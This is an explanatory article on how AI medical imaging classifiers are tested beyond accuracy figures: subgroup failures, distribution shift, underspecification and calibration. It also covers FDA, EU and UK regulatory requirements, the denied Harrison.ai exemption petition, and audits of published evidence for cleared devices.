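# Safety testing of AI medical imaging classifiers beyond accuracy metrics

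## What does an accuracy figure say about a diagnostic classifier, and what does it leave out?

Diagnostic AI for medical images is software that estimates whether a disease is present from an X-ray, CT scan, retinal photograph or picture of a skin lesion. Its core is a classifier, a model that takes an image and returns a score for each possible finding. Developers train the classifier on thousands of images with known diagnoses, adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its scores match those diagnoses. They then measure how often it is right on images not used in training. Researchers, hospitals and regulators rely heavily on that figure when they judge whether a product is good enough for patients.

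Safety testing beyond accuracy starts with the cases that an accuracy figure can miss. In one method, search-based testing, a program alters or generates images and uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. It looks for outputs that violate a safety requirement, which is a condition set before testing begins. How much this search can add depends on what accuracy testing already covers.

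### From pixels to an alert

A chest X-ray of a patient with sudden breathlessness reaches the software as a grid of brightness values. The software first shrinks the image to the size the network accepts. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), for example, resized every chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. The network combines these numbers through many layers and produces one score between 0 and 1 for each finding. It might give 0.62 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung) and 0.08 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. If the pneumothorax threshold is 0.40, the score of 0.62 counts as a yes and the product raises an alert, perhaps by moving the image to the top of a radiologist's queue.

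Testers choose the threshold, and they do not always choose the same one for the same classifier. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) used a threshold of 20.9% for a melanoma classifier on one set of photographs and 31.0% on another, to match dermatologists' sensitivity on each set.

To mark the classifier right or wrong, testers also need a reference standard to establish who really had the disease. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves the term "gold standard" for a method free of error. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a test of the commercial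 product ChestEye, used radiologists' written reports, which language-processing software had converted into diagnoses. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans instead. The choice can affect the accuracy figure. If the reference is the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, a patient whose small pneumothorax the radiologist overlooked counts as healthy, and a classifier that detects it is marked as giving a false positive.

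Sensitivity and specificity are measured at a chosen threshold against a reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

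A good AUC does not determine how well the product performs at a fixed threshold. The trial protocol *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* reports results for one system on X-rays from outside its development data. The AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.96 for pneumothorax and 0.95 for pleural effusion. But the system detected every pneumothorax in the test, with a specificity of 79%, and missed a fifth of the effusions, with a specificity of 92%.

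Accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, can mislead when few patients have the condition. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, a classifier that never raises an alert is 98% accurate but misses all 20. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise 19 correct alerts and 98 false ones for the same patients, so only about one alert in six would be correct.

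### What 300 cases can show

If a classifier flags 285 of the 300 patients with the disease in a test set, its sensitivity is 95%. Another 300 patients from the same hospitals would have given a slightly different number, so testers report a confidence interval. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. This means that if testers repeated the test many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity.

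In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) checked how such intervals behave by drawing thousands of simulated test sets from the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks. For a typical classification metric, an interval ten percentage points wide required about 250 cases. The interval in the example is narrower because rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample. For balanced accuracy (sensitivity averaged over the classes), an interval five points wide required around 1,000 cases.

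If the 300 patients are a fair sample, a hospital serving the same population can expect the classifier to miss between 30 and 80 of its next 1,000 diseased patients. A collection of failures, however alarming, does not give a rate. The hospital can also compare two products by running both on the same images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes testing on held-out data as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the same source.

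Sensitivity is an average over all diseased cases, so small groups barely affect it. In a test set with 300 diseased cases, one type of scanner might supply only six (2%). A classifier with 95% overall sensitivity misses 15 of the 300, and those 15 could include all six cases from that scanner or none of them. Looking at the six cases separately does not help much either, because a classifier that detects only 61% of diseased cases from that scanner would still detect all six about one time in twenty.

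The same reasoning gives a shortcut for tests with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and gave it for n above 30. A test of 300 cases without a failure is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without one. The cases must also be independent, because ten images of one patient provide much less evidence than images of ten patients.

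### Whose images the figure describes

Everything so far assumes that future patients resemble the test patients. The usual first check, internal validation, tests the classifier on unseen images from the same dataset as its training images. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that the training and test images then share the same hospital, time period and ethnic mix. External validation uses images from another source.

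A classifier's accuracy can differ between testing and use because of distribution shift, a difference between the images it was built on and those it is used on. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) lists patient demographics, scanner hardware and imaging protocols as common sources of this shift. Doctors knew a version of this problem long before AI. Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on how patients present and which tests they have already had. The STARD checklist therefore calls for studies to report where, when and how they recruited patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) includes 18 new or modified items for AI, some of them on datasets and bias.

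The review *Radiology artificial intelligence* found external validation in only 31% of the studies it covered. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance was 6% lower on average on external data than on internal data. Results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and about one study in five lost more than 10%. Another systematic review, cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, found losses of more than 10% in 24% of studies. So most classifiers maintain their performance tolerably well on external data, but a sizeable minority do not, and nobody can tell from the internal result alone which kind they have.

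External validation is the best direct answer to distribution shift, but it covers only the places where someone has collected images. It requires large, matched and labelled sets of cases, which Stammel and colleagues note may not exist for rare conditions, new scanners or individual clinics. The result is also usually an average, which can hide as much as the original accuracy figure did.

### Averages that hide failing subgroups

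The best-known example involves pneumothorax. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with published results. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

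Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, the overall result mostly reflected performance on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A class such as "pneumothorax" contains distinct subsets that nobody has labelled, and the larger subsets dominate the average.

Subgroup analysis, which means computing the same metrics separately for each group, narrows this gap, but it is hard to know which groups to examine. Experts can list them in advance, but they will miss any they don't foresee. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did here, but they will find only those a person can see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a less laborious method, in which an algorithm grouped the diseased test images by the features that the classifier had extracted from them. This worked on the chest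 X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. The same method barely separated the subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

Some groups of images on which a classifier may perform differently are not recorded in any hospital database. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), who work at the vendor AZmed, sorted chest X-rays by how each image's signal divides between coarse and fine detail. The AUC varied more across these groups than across random groups of the same size and disease mix, at times nearly twice as much. An analysis by age, sex and scanner could have missed this variation. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues more generally that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers.

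### Equal scores, different failures

A classifier with no obvious weak subgroup in its test set may still be one of many that would have scored the same. Neural network training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers give a different model. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, so that the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

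Researchers trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed used to start the final training stage. Their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set. The effect of the new camera therefore depended on the random seed, whereas plain distribution shift would have hurt all ten copies in much the same way.

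Lockfisch and colleagues repeated the idea on a larger scale, with 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. By their main statistical test, nearly all the models in each set of 50 were indistinguishable in accuracy. Yet the share of images on which the models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Small test sets explain part of the apparent equality (the ultrasound set had only 156 images), and a more sensitive test that compares models image by image did find differences between many of them. But whether or not the models are equally accurate, a diagnosis that changes with the seed is a problem for the patient. The workshop paper *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the same concern to product comparisons. If two seeds of the same model can differ significantly,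 a significant difference between two different models may not show that one is better.

External validation narrows this gap if testers run the exact model that will be used. A good external result for one copy does not carry over to a retrained copy with the same internal score. Running several models together and sending the cases where they disagree to a doctor also helps, but Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that all the models got wrong in the same way, which this method cannot detect.

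Calibration is another useful check. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 0.9, about 90% really have the disease. The AUC doesn't measure this, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In the retinal experiment, two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth, a difference the standard test had missed. The check has to use images from the new setting, because results on familiar images may not carry over. In a study by Young and colleagues, which also found that rotating a photograph could change a diagnosis, validation images suggested that a melanoma classifier would be right 90.7% of the time on a set of teledermatology photographs, but it was right 77.2% of the time.

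### Errors that weigh the same only in the metric

Two classifiers that each miss 15 of 300 pneumothoraces both have a sensitivity of 95%, even if one misses patients already being treated with chest drains and the other misses patients whom nobody has diagnosed. The second classifier's errors are more dangerous because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out, an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

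The mismatch can also make a classifier look worse than it is. In the bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 for abnormalities overall, partly because the labels marked just 60% of the images with that disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this weakness unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. They were more concerned that serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease, so the most seriously ill patients often have the least effect on the average.

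A threshold can reflect how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, but it applies the same weighting to every patient with that finding. External validation and calibration don't solve this problem, since both still count each case equally. Subgroup analysis helps if clinicians first decide which errors would do the most harm and testers then report those cases separately. STARD partly covers this by recommending that studies report how severe the disease was among their patients. Splitting the cases this way quickly leaves small samples. In a test of a hip-fracture classifier that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues analysed, sensitivity was 98.1% over 643 fractures and 90.0% for the subtle ones, which a tired doctor might also overlook. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for the second figure is roughly 76% to 96%.

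## What must a manufacturer show before a diagnostic AI product is sold?

A manufacturer chooses the test images, the reference standard, the threshold and the subgroups to report. A regulator then decides whether the results justify selling the product. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

### Three routes to the US market

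US law sorts medical devices into three classes, and a device's class largely determines how much its manufacturer must prove. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) describes these classes. Class I devices need only meet the general controls that apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and FDA knows too little about them to write adequate special controls. They need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the individual device is safe and effective.

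The common types of diagnostic imaging software are class II devices, and most products reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies FDA and cannot sell the product until the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and technical differences must not raise different questions about safety. So FDA compares a new chest X-ray product with an older one rather than with a fixed pass mark. Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that FDA cleared this way in 2025 (*FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

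A product with no predicate can take the De Novo route. FDA reviews the first device of its kind, classifies the new type and writes the controls for it, and later products can use that device as their predicate. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA Classifies Three Radiology Devices Into Class II* that FDA had placed two types of radiology software in class II after De Novo requests. On the same day, the agency moved medical image analyzers, which mark suspicious areas for a doctor to check, from class III to class II. FDA (2020) summarised in its order a comment asking for a further control that would require manufacturers to collect data after sale when necessary, but the current rule for image analyzers does not include one.

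### Four kinds of software

The special controls for diagnostic imaging software are in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR. Four sections matter most here.

| Type of software | Section | What the clinician gets | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer | 892.2060 | An assessment of a lesion already found on the image | Whether readers do better with the software; standalone performance |
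| Medical image analyzer | 892.2070 | Marks on areas that may be abnormal, without a diagnosis | Whether readers do better with the software; standalone performance |
| Triage and notification software | 892.2080 | An alert that an urgent image is waiting, without a location | Whether triage works, for example through faster review; standalone performance |
| Detection and diagnosis software | 892.2090 | The presence, location and characteristics of a finding | Whether readers do better with the software; standalone performance, including accuracy of location |

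A product's type depends on what it shows the clinician and for what purpose, so the same classifier can face different tests. For example, a network might score chest X-rays for pneumothorax. If the product only moves high-scoring images up the radiologist's queue, it is triage software, and the manufacturer must show that the right images get read sooner. If it also outlines the collapsed lung and names the finding, it is detection and diagnosis software, and the manufacturer must show that doctors diagnose better with it.

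The triage rule requires less on this point because triage software, as defined in section 892.2080, cannot remove any case from the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. If the software misses a pneumothorax, that image should wait no longer than it would have without the software, unless false alarms move other images ahead of it.

### What standalone tests and reader studies measure

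A standalone test runs the software on a set of images, without a clinician, and compares its outputs with the reference standard. It measures the classifier's sensitivity, specificity or AUC.

A reader study measures how much the software changes clinicians' accuracy. In the usual design, called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC), a group of radiologists reads the same images with and without the software, often several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The confidence interval for the change in accuracy has to account for variation among both patients and radiologists. This requires many readings, which makes the studies expensive. With 15 readers and 300 cases, the radiologists have to produce 9,000 readings, while a standalone test only requires the software to process the 300 cases.

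The rules for cancer diagnosis software and for image analyzers both require results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". Section 892.2090 has a similar requirement and adds that the readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience, so a study with chest specialists as readers would not be enough for a product intended for emergency doctors.

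The rule for image analyzers allows for standalone tests, a side-by-side comparison or a reader study, "as applicable", and the rule for detection and diagnosis software is worded almost identically. Manufacturers and FDA therefore settle much of the study design product by product. In practice, image analyzers are expected to undergo both kinds of test, according to *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics.

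FDA has also published two guidance documents on detection software. One covers clinical performance studies. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers the 510(k) submission as a whole. Both exclude the software types in sections 892.2060 and 892.2090. They were not written for products that offer a diagnosis, but a company making such a product can borrow ideas from them.

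Good standalone results do not guarantee that doctors will do better. The best evidence is a large 2015 analysis of screening mammograms that radiologists had read with and without traditional detection software, cited in the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). The software did not improve sensitivity, specificity or the overall cancer detection rate, and some subsets of radiologists had lower sensitivity when they used it. Image analyzers were still in class III at the time, so even the strictest US route had not ensured a benefit in everyday practice. The software was much weaker than today's neural networks, so the result is better evidence of the need to test doctors and software together than of how current products would do.

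Reader studies are limited because the readers know they are in a study and can review only a small number of images. The small sample contains few examples of any rare problem, so a large standalone test is more informative about rare failures of the software itself.

### Subgroups, image quality and robustness

The special controls are fairly demanding on subgroups. All four rules require the test set to include enough cases from "important cohorts" for the manufacturer to estimate performance in each, with a confidence interval. These cohorts include groups defined by patients' other diseases, by how the images were acquired and by clinically relevant confounders, meaning factors that could distort the result. The labelling must summarise results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. For detection and diagnosis software, the examples also include patient demographics,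 medical history and the user's experience.

The rules do not set a minimum performance for any subgroup or a maximum width for the confidence interval. Suppose a manufacturer tests its software on scans of 30 diseased patients from one type of scanner, and the software flags 27. The sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 97%. The manufacturer has characterised performance in that cohort, but a hospital that owns the scanner still does not know whether to expect the software to miss one diseased patient in four or one in thirty. FDA reviewers can use their judgement to object that this estimate is too imprecise.

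The rules also do not require a manufacturer to look for patient groups that nobody has suggested. They would cover a split between pneumothorax patients with and without chest drains, since a drain is an obvious confounder once a radiologist has noticed it.

The rules cover image quality mainly in their labelling requirements. Manufacturers must warn users about conditions under which the software could fail or fall short of its "expected performance level", and the rules give poor image quality as one example. Manufacturers must also list compatible scanners and imaging protocols. But the rules do not require a test on deliberately blurred, rotated or badly exposed images. A manufacturer could write the warning from experience, or from general knowledge of what makes X-rays hard to read, without measuring how quickly performance falls as image quality worsens.

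The word "robustness" does not appear in any of the four sections. The closest requirements are for software documentation, which must include a hazard analysis and system-level tests with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer could use these to set and test a safety requirement, such as that a small rotation of the image must never remove a pneumothorax alert, but the text does not require this.

FDA is still working on more detailed advice. In January 2025 it published a draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which it described as recommending what documents and information to include in a marketing submission, along with advice on design and development. FDA put the draft on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, and in April 2026 the head of its device center told MedTech Dive that staff were still going through the comments. On 1 October FDA moved it up, and finalising it is now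 among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final guidance will still be a recommendation, and the special controls will remain the binding text.

### The petition to skip FDA review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, whose software is available to half of Australia's radiologists, petitioned FDA to let companies that already held a 510(k) clearance for one of the four types of software sell new products without submitting another 510(k). For triage software, the earlier clearance would have to be for triage software too. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would be enough, so a company with a cleared image analyzer could sell diagnostic software without a further review.

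The special controls would have stayed in force, so manufacturers would still have had to run the tests, but the FDA would no longer have checked the results before sale. In exchange, companies would have monitored their products after sale and supplied them only to sites with a training programme.

By law, FDA has 180 days to respond to such a petition, after which the petition counts as granted. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Harrison.ai filed on 22 October, FDA published the petition on 29 December, and the comment period closed on 27 February 2026. FDA denied the petition on 1 April, less than three weeks before the deadline.

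One factor FDA considers for an exemption is whether users would readily detect changes that affect safety before those changes cause harm or, failing that, whether the changes would not materially change the risk of injury or misdiagnosis. This factor turned out to be central. Harrison.ai argued that radiologists look at the images anyway and would notice if the software went wrong.

### What the commenters wanted

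FDA received more than 45 comments on the petition, and Carey reports that most opposed it. Innolitics (2026) tallied 20 submissions and found six in support, six opposed and eight in favour under certain conditions. The difference may reflect which comments each source counted and how it classified them. For instance, Innolitics lists the American College of Radiology as an opponent, but the College's letter takes no outright position and mostly sets out conditions for granting the petition.

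Companies argued for the exemption largely by comparing their US products with those sold abroad. Harrison.ai, AZmed, Radiobotics and Quibim all told FDA that their US products covered much less than their European versions, and they blamed regulation rather than science. Harrison.ai's full chest X-ray product looks for more than 100 findings, but its nine US clearances cover 13 uses across chest X-rays and brain CT.

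The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), opposed the petition because radiology AI can fail silently. A missed finding looks the same as a normal result, whereas a scanner fault is usually obvious. RSNA also argued that clearance of one product is not good evidence about the next, because performance depends on the training data, the patients and the type of image. It added that many practices already report that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

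Radiologists quoted in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) worried about who would check products if the FDA granted the petition. Large hospitals might manage it, but small practices have neither the staff nor any dedicated payment for validating AI. They would also have lost the 510(k) summaries, which are the main public source on a product's performance and which audits rely on to examine what companies tested. If the FDA did grant the petition, the College wanted it to require public summaries for each device and participation in an independent national registry that would track performance.

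The College made one suggestion that favored the companies. It argued that if only doctors qualified to read the images on their own could use a product, reader studies might matter less, and FDA could consider relying on the product's standalone performance.

### Why FDA refused

FDA rejected the petition in a 16-page letter, explaining that a clearance is a finding about one device compared with one predicate. Carey quotes the agency as writing that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes behind even the cleared device, let alone future ones. The agency also objected to treating the software types as interchangeable, because testing whether a program can find a lesion takes different methods from testing whether it can score a lesion that a doctor has pointed out.

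The plans for monitoring after sale did not persuade FDA either. Each company would have judged the risk of its own device and chosen a plan proportionate to it, and the petition gave the agency no way to assess individual plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, notes that the agency also gave reasons why it could not legally grant the exemption.

FDA said that radiologists may not notice the software's errors because often nobody knows the correct answer in time. When software marks an area on a screening mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark is right. A radiologist who disagrees with the software does not know which of them is wrong, and one who agrees has no reason to investigate. This seems to me the strongest part of FDA's refusal.

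### Every product on hold

The letter also stated that FDA had placed a hold on every 510(k) it cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. A hold stops the review clock while the manufacturer answers questions. According to Carey, the reasons in each case included deficiencies in the performance testing methods or results, and many of the manufacturers already had an earlier authorization for similar software.

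Harrison.ai's petition proposed keeping the testing requirements but dropping the check. The statistic suggests that experienced companies often fall short of those requirements on the first attempt.

Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion in its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company argued that if every submission runs into trouble, the expectations themselves "merit a closer look". It gives a slightly weaker version of the statistic, in which performance testing is the reason "in most cases" rather than part of the reason in all of them. It wants FDA to consider accepting standalone studies instead of reader studies as the main evidence, and to make more use of data from other countries. It also wants the agency to track how often companies remove findings from a product in response to regulatory feedback, which the statistics currently don't record.

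The company has a point about products with many findings. A test set needs enough patients with each finding, and these are hard to collect when the finding is rare. A reader study covering 100 findings could become unmanageable. But when a product covers that many, poor performance on one of them is also easier to miss.

The hold statistic cannot settle the argument because it covers only products that FDA eventually cleared. The review protected patients if the holds led manufacturers to fix the software or add a warning, but Harrison.ai is right to complain if they led only to more paperwork. The case for replacing reader studies is weaker because it depends on clinicians routinely checking the software's output, and the mammography results give some reason to doubt that such checking is enough.

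As an alternative, the FDA lets companies agree with it in advance on certain future changes to a product through a predetermined change control plan.

### The European Union

European companies follow the Medical Device Regulation, which classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could do and has no equivalent of the four US software types. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa, but it moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark and go on sale.

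The core of that evidence is the clinical evaluation. The manufacturer plans how to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. It then gathers the clinical data and keeps the evaluation up to date after sale. It also decides how much clinical evidence is enough and must justify that choice. The Regulation does not require a reader study for diagnostic software. This flexibility may help explain why companies sell products in Europe that cover more findings, but that does not show whether European demands are sensible or too lax.

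The EU's AI Act will add further duties. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body, as most diagnostic classifiers do. Article 15 requires such systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their operating environment.

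Unlike the US special controls, the Act makes robustness a separate requirement. It does not define an appropriate level of robustness or list the image changes a classifier should withstand, and it leaves much of that detail to technical standards. Another article requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the manufacturer defined beforehand. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with an ordinary accuracy target, or with a limit on how often a change of scanner may alter a diagnosis.

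These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to two dates, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply to diagnostic imaging software from 2 August 2028, the date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, including the Medical Device Regulation. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for screening job applicants.

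### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices under 2002 regulations based on the EU directives that preceded the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers can use the British UKCA mark, and the agency also accepts many products with a CE mark, so the same evidence often serves for both the British and European markets. The 2002 regulations place some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers can certify their own products. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from both agencies have discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, which is a different kind of product from a classifier that scores an X-ray.

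## What testing have products on the market actually had?

A manufacturer's full submission to FDA is not public, but a short summary usually is, and most audits of AI devices count what those summaries contain. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, found documents for 717 of the 723 radiology AI devices that FDA authorised between November 1995 and June 2024. The documents described clinical testing for 208 devices (29%), testing with a person using the software for 56 (8%), and prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data, for 33 (5%). They described all three for only six devices.

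These low figures partly reflect which products are on the list. Since 2016 the most common product codes, FDA's labels for device types, have been two codes for image management and processing. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) left those codes out and covered only deep learning software that helps to interpret medical images. It found 104 products cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage software, for which the main evidence is a standalone test, and most of the remaining 43 or so would normally need a reader study. The two counts cover different dates and specialties, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. But many of the radiology devices with no human testing were probably of a kind for which FDA does not ask for it.

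The word "clinical" also causes confusion. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by FDA staff, classes standalone tests as "nonclinical", a broad category that also includes tests of whether a metal part wears out. A manufacturer could therefore run its classifier on thousands of stored X-rays and truthfully report no clinical testing. Some products have had extensive testing of both kinds. The review *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* describes one whose FDA documents report a standalone test on 8,918 X-rays and a study in which 24 readers interpreted 480 examinations.

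### Not done, or not published?

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, come closest to distinguishing untested devices from those with missing information. They examined the FDA pages and summaries of 903 AI devices across all specialties. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that they had not done one for 218 (24%). For the other 180 (20%), the documents did not show whether a study had been done.

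So it is fair to say that clinical studies, though not necessarily all testing, were "not done" for about a quarter of the devices. The 505 reported studies are often hard to judge because manufacturers gave no design for 259 of them. They described the others as retrospective (193), prospective (41) or randomised (12). The 56% is also nearly double the figure from Sivakumar and colleagues, although the two lists of devices overlap heavily, so the result evidently depends a lot on what an auditor counts as a clinical study.

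The law requires manufacturers to give little detail about their tests. Under eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, a manufacturer that relies on performance data must provide "a brief discussion" of its nonclinical tests and another of its clinical tests. The clinical discussion must describe the people tested and the safety or effectiveness results "where applicable". The required items do not include sensitivity, sample size or number of hospitals. According to eCFR, a manufacturer can instead file a 510(k) statement promising to supply information on request.

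*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023. About 47% of the summaries omitted the study design, 53% the sample size and 82% the number of sites. Only 24% gave a sensitivity. Some of the devices don't make diagnoses, so they have no sensitivity to report. But the special controls require standalone results for diagnostic classifiers, so when a classifier's summary lacks a sensitivity, the manufacturer almost certainly measured it but didn't publish it.

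Where manufacturers did give numbers, the median sample size was 300 and the median number of sites was four. A sample of 300 can give a reasonable estimate of average performance, but it includes only a few cases from an unusual scanner or of a rare form of the disease.

Lin and colleagues found that the share of summaries with an assessment of bias between patient groups rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, while the share with results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices that FDA authorised in 2024 had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The agency authorised another 331 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, so audits that stop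 in 2023 or 2024 omit many of the devices now on the market.

### Three devices out of 1,357

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covered every AI device that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although its table classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results posted on the trial registry, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome that patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

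To link devices to published studies, the team used a program to search FDA's 510(k) summary pages for ClinicalTrials.gov registration numbers. They then searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for articles carrying the same numbers. They also searched PubMed for device and manufacturer names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

The first step can miss many trials because it finds one only if the manufacturer put the registration number in the summary, and the summaries are brief. It can't find a trial that began after clearance, because the manufacturer had already written the summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies, that they could not open every summary in full, and that manufacturers may hold unpublished results. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures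 do not show that AI devices have less evidence than other devices.

Audits that search the literature by product name find far more. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) covered 173 radiology products with a European CE mark and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of them, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020.

| Audit | Devices | What counted as evidence | Share with it |
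|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 US, radiology | Clinical testing described in FDA documents | 29% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 US, all specialties | Clinical performance study reported in FDA documents | 56% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 US, all specialties | Peer-reviewed paper found through product, company or institution names | 39% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 US, all specialties | Peer-reviewed paper linked through a trial number | 0.9% |
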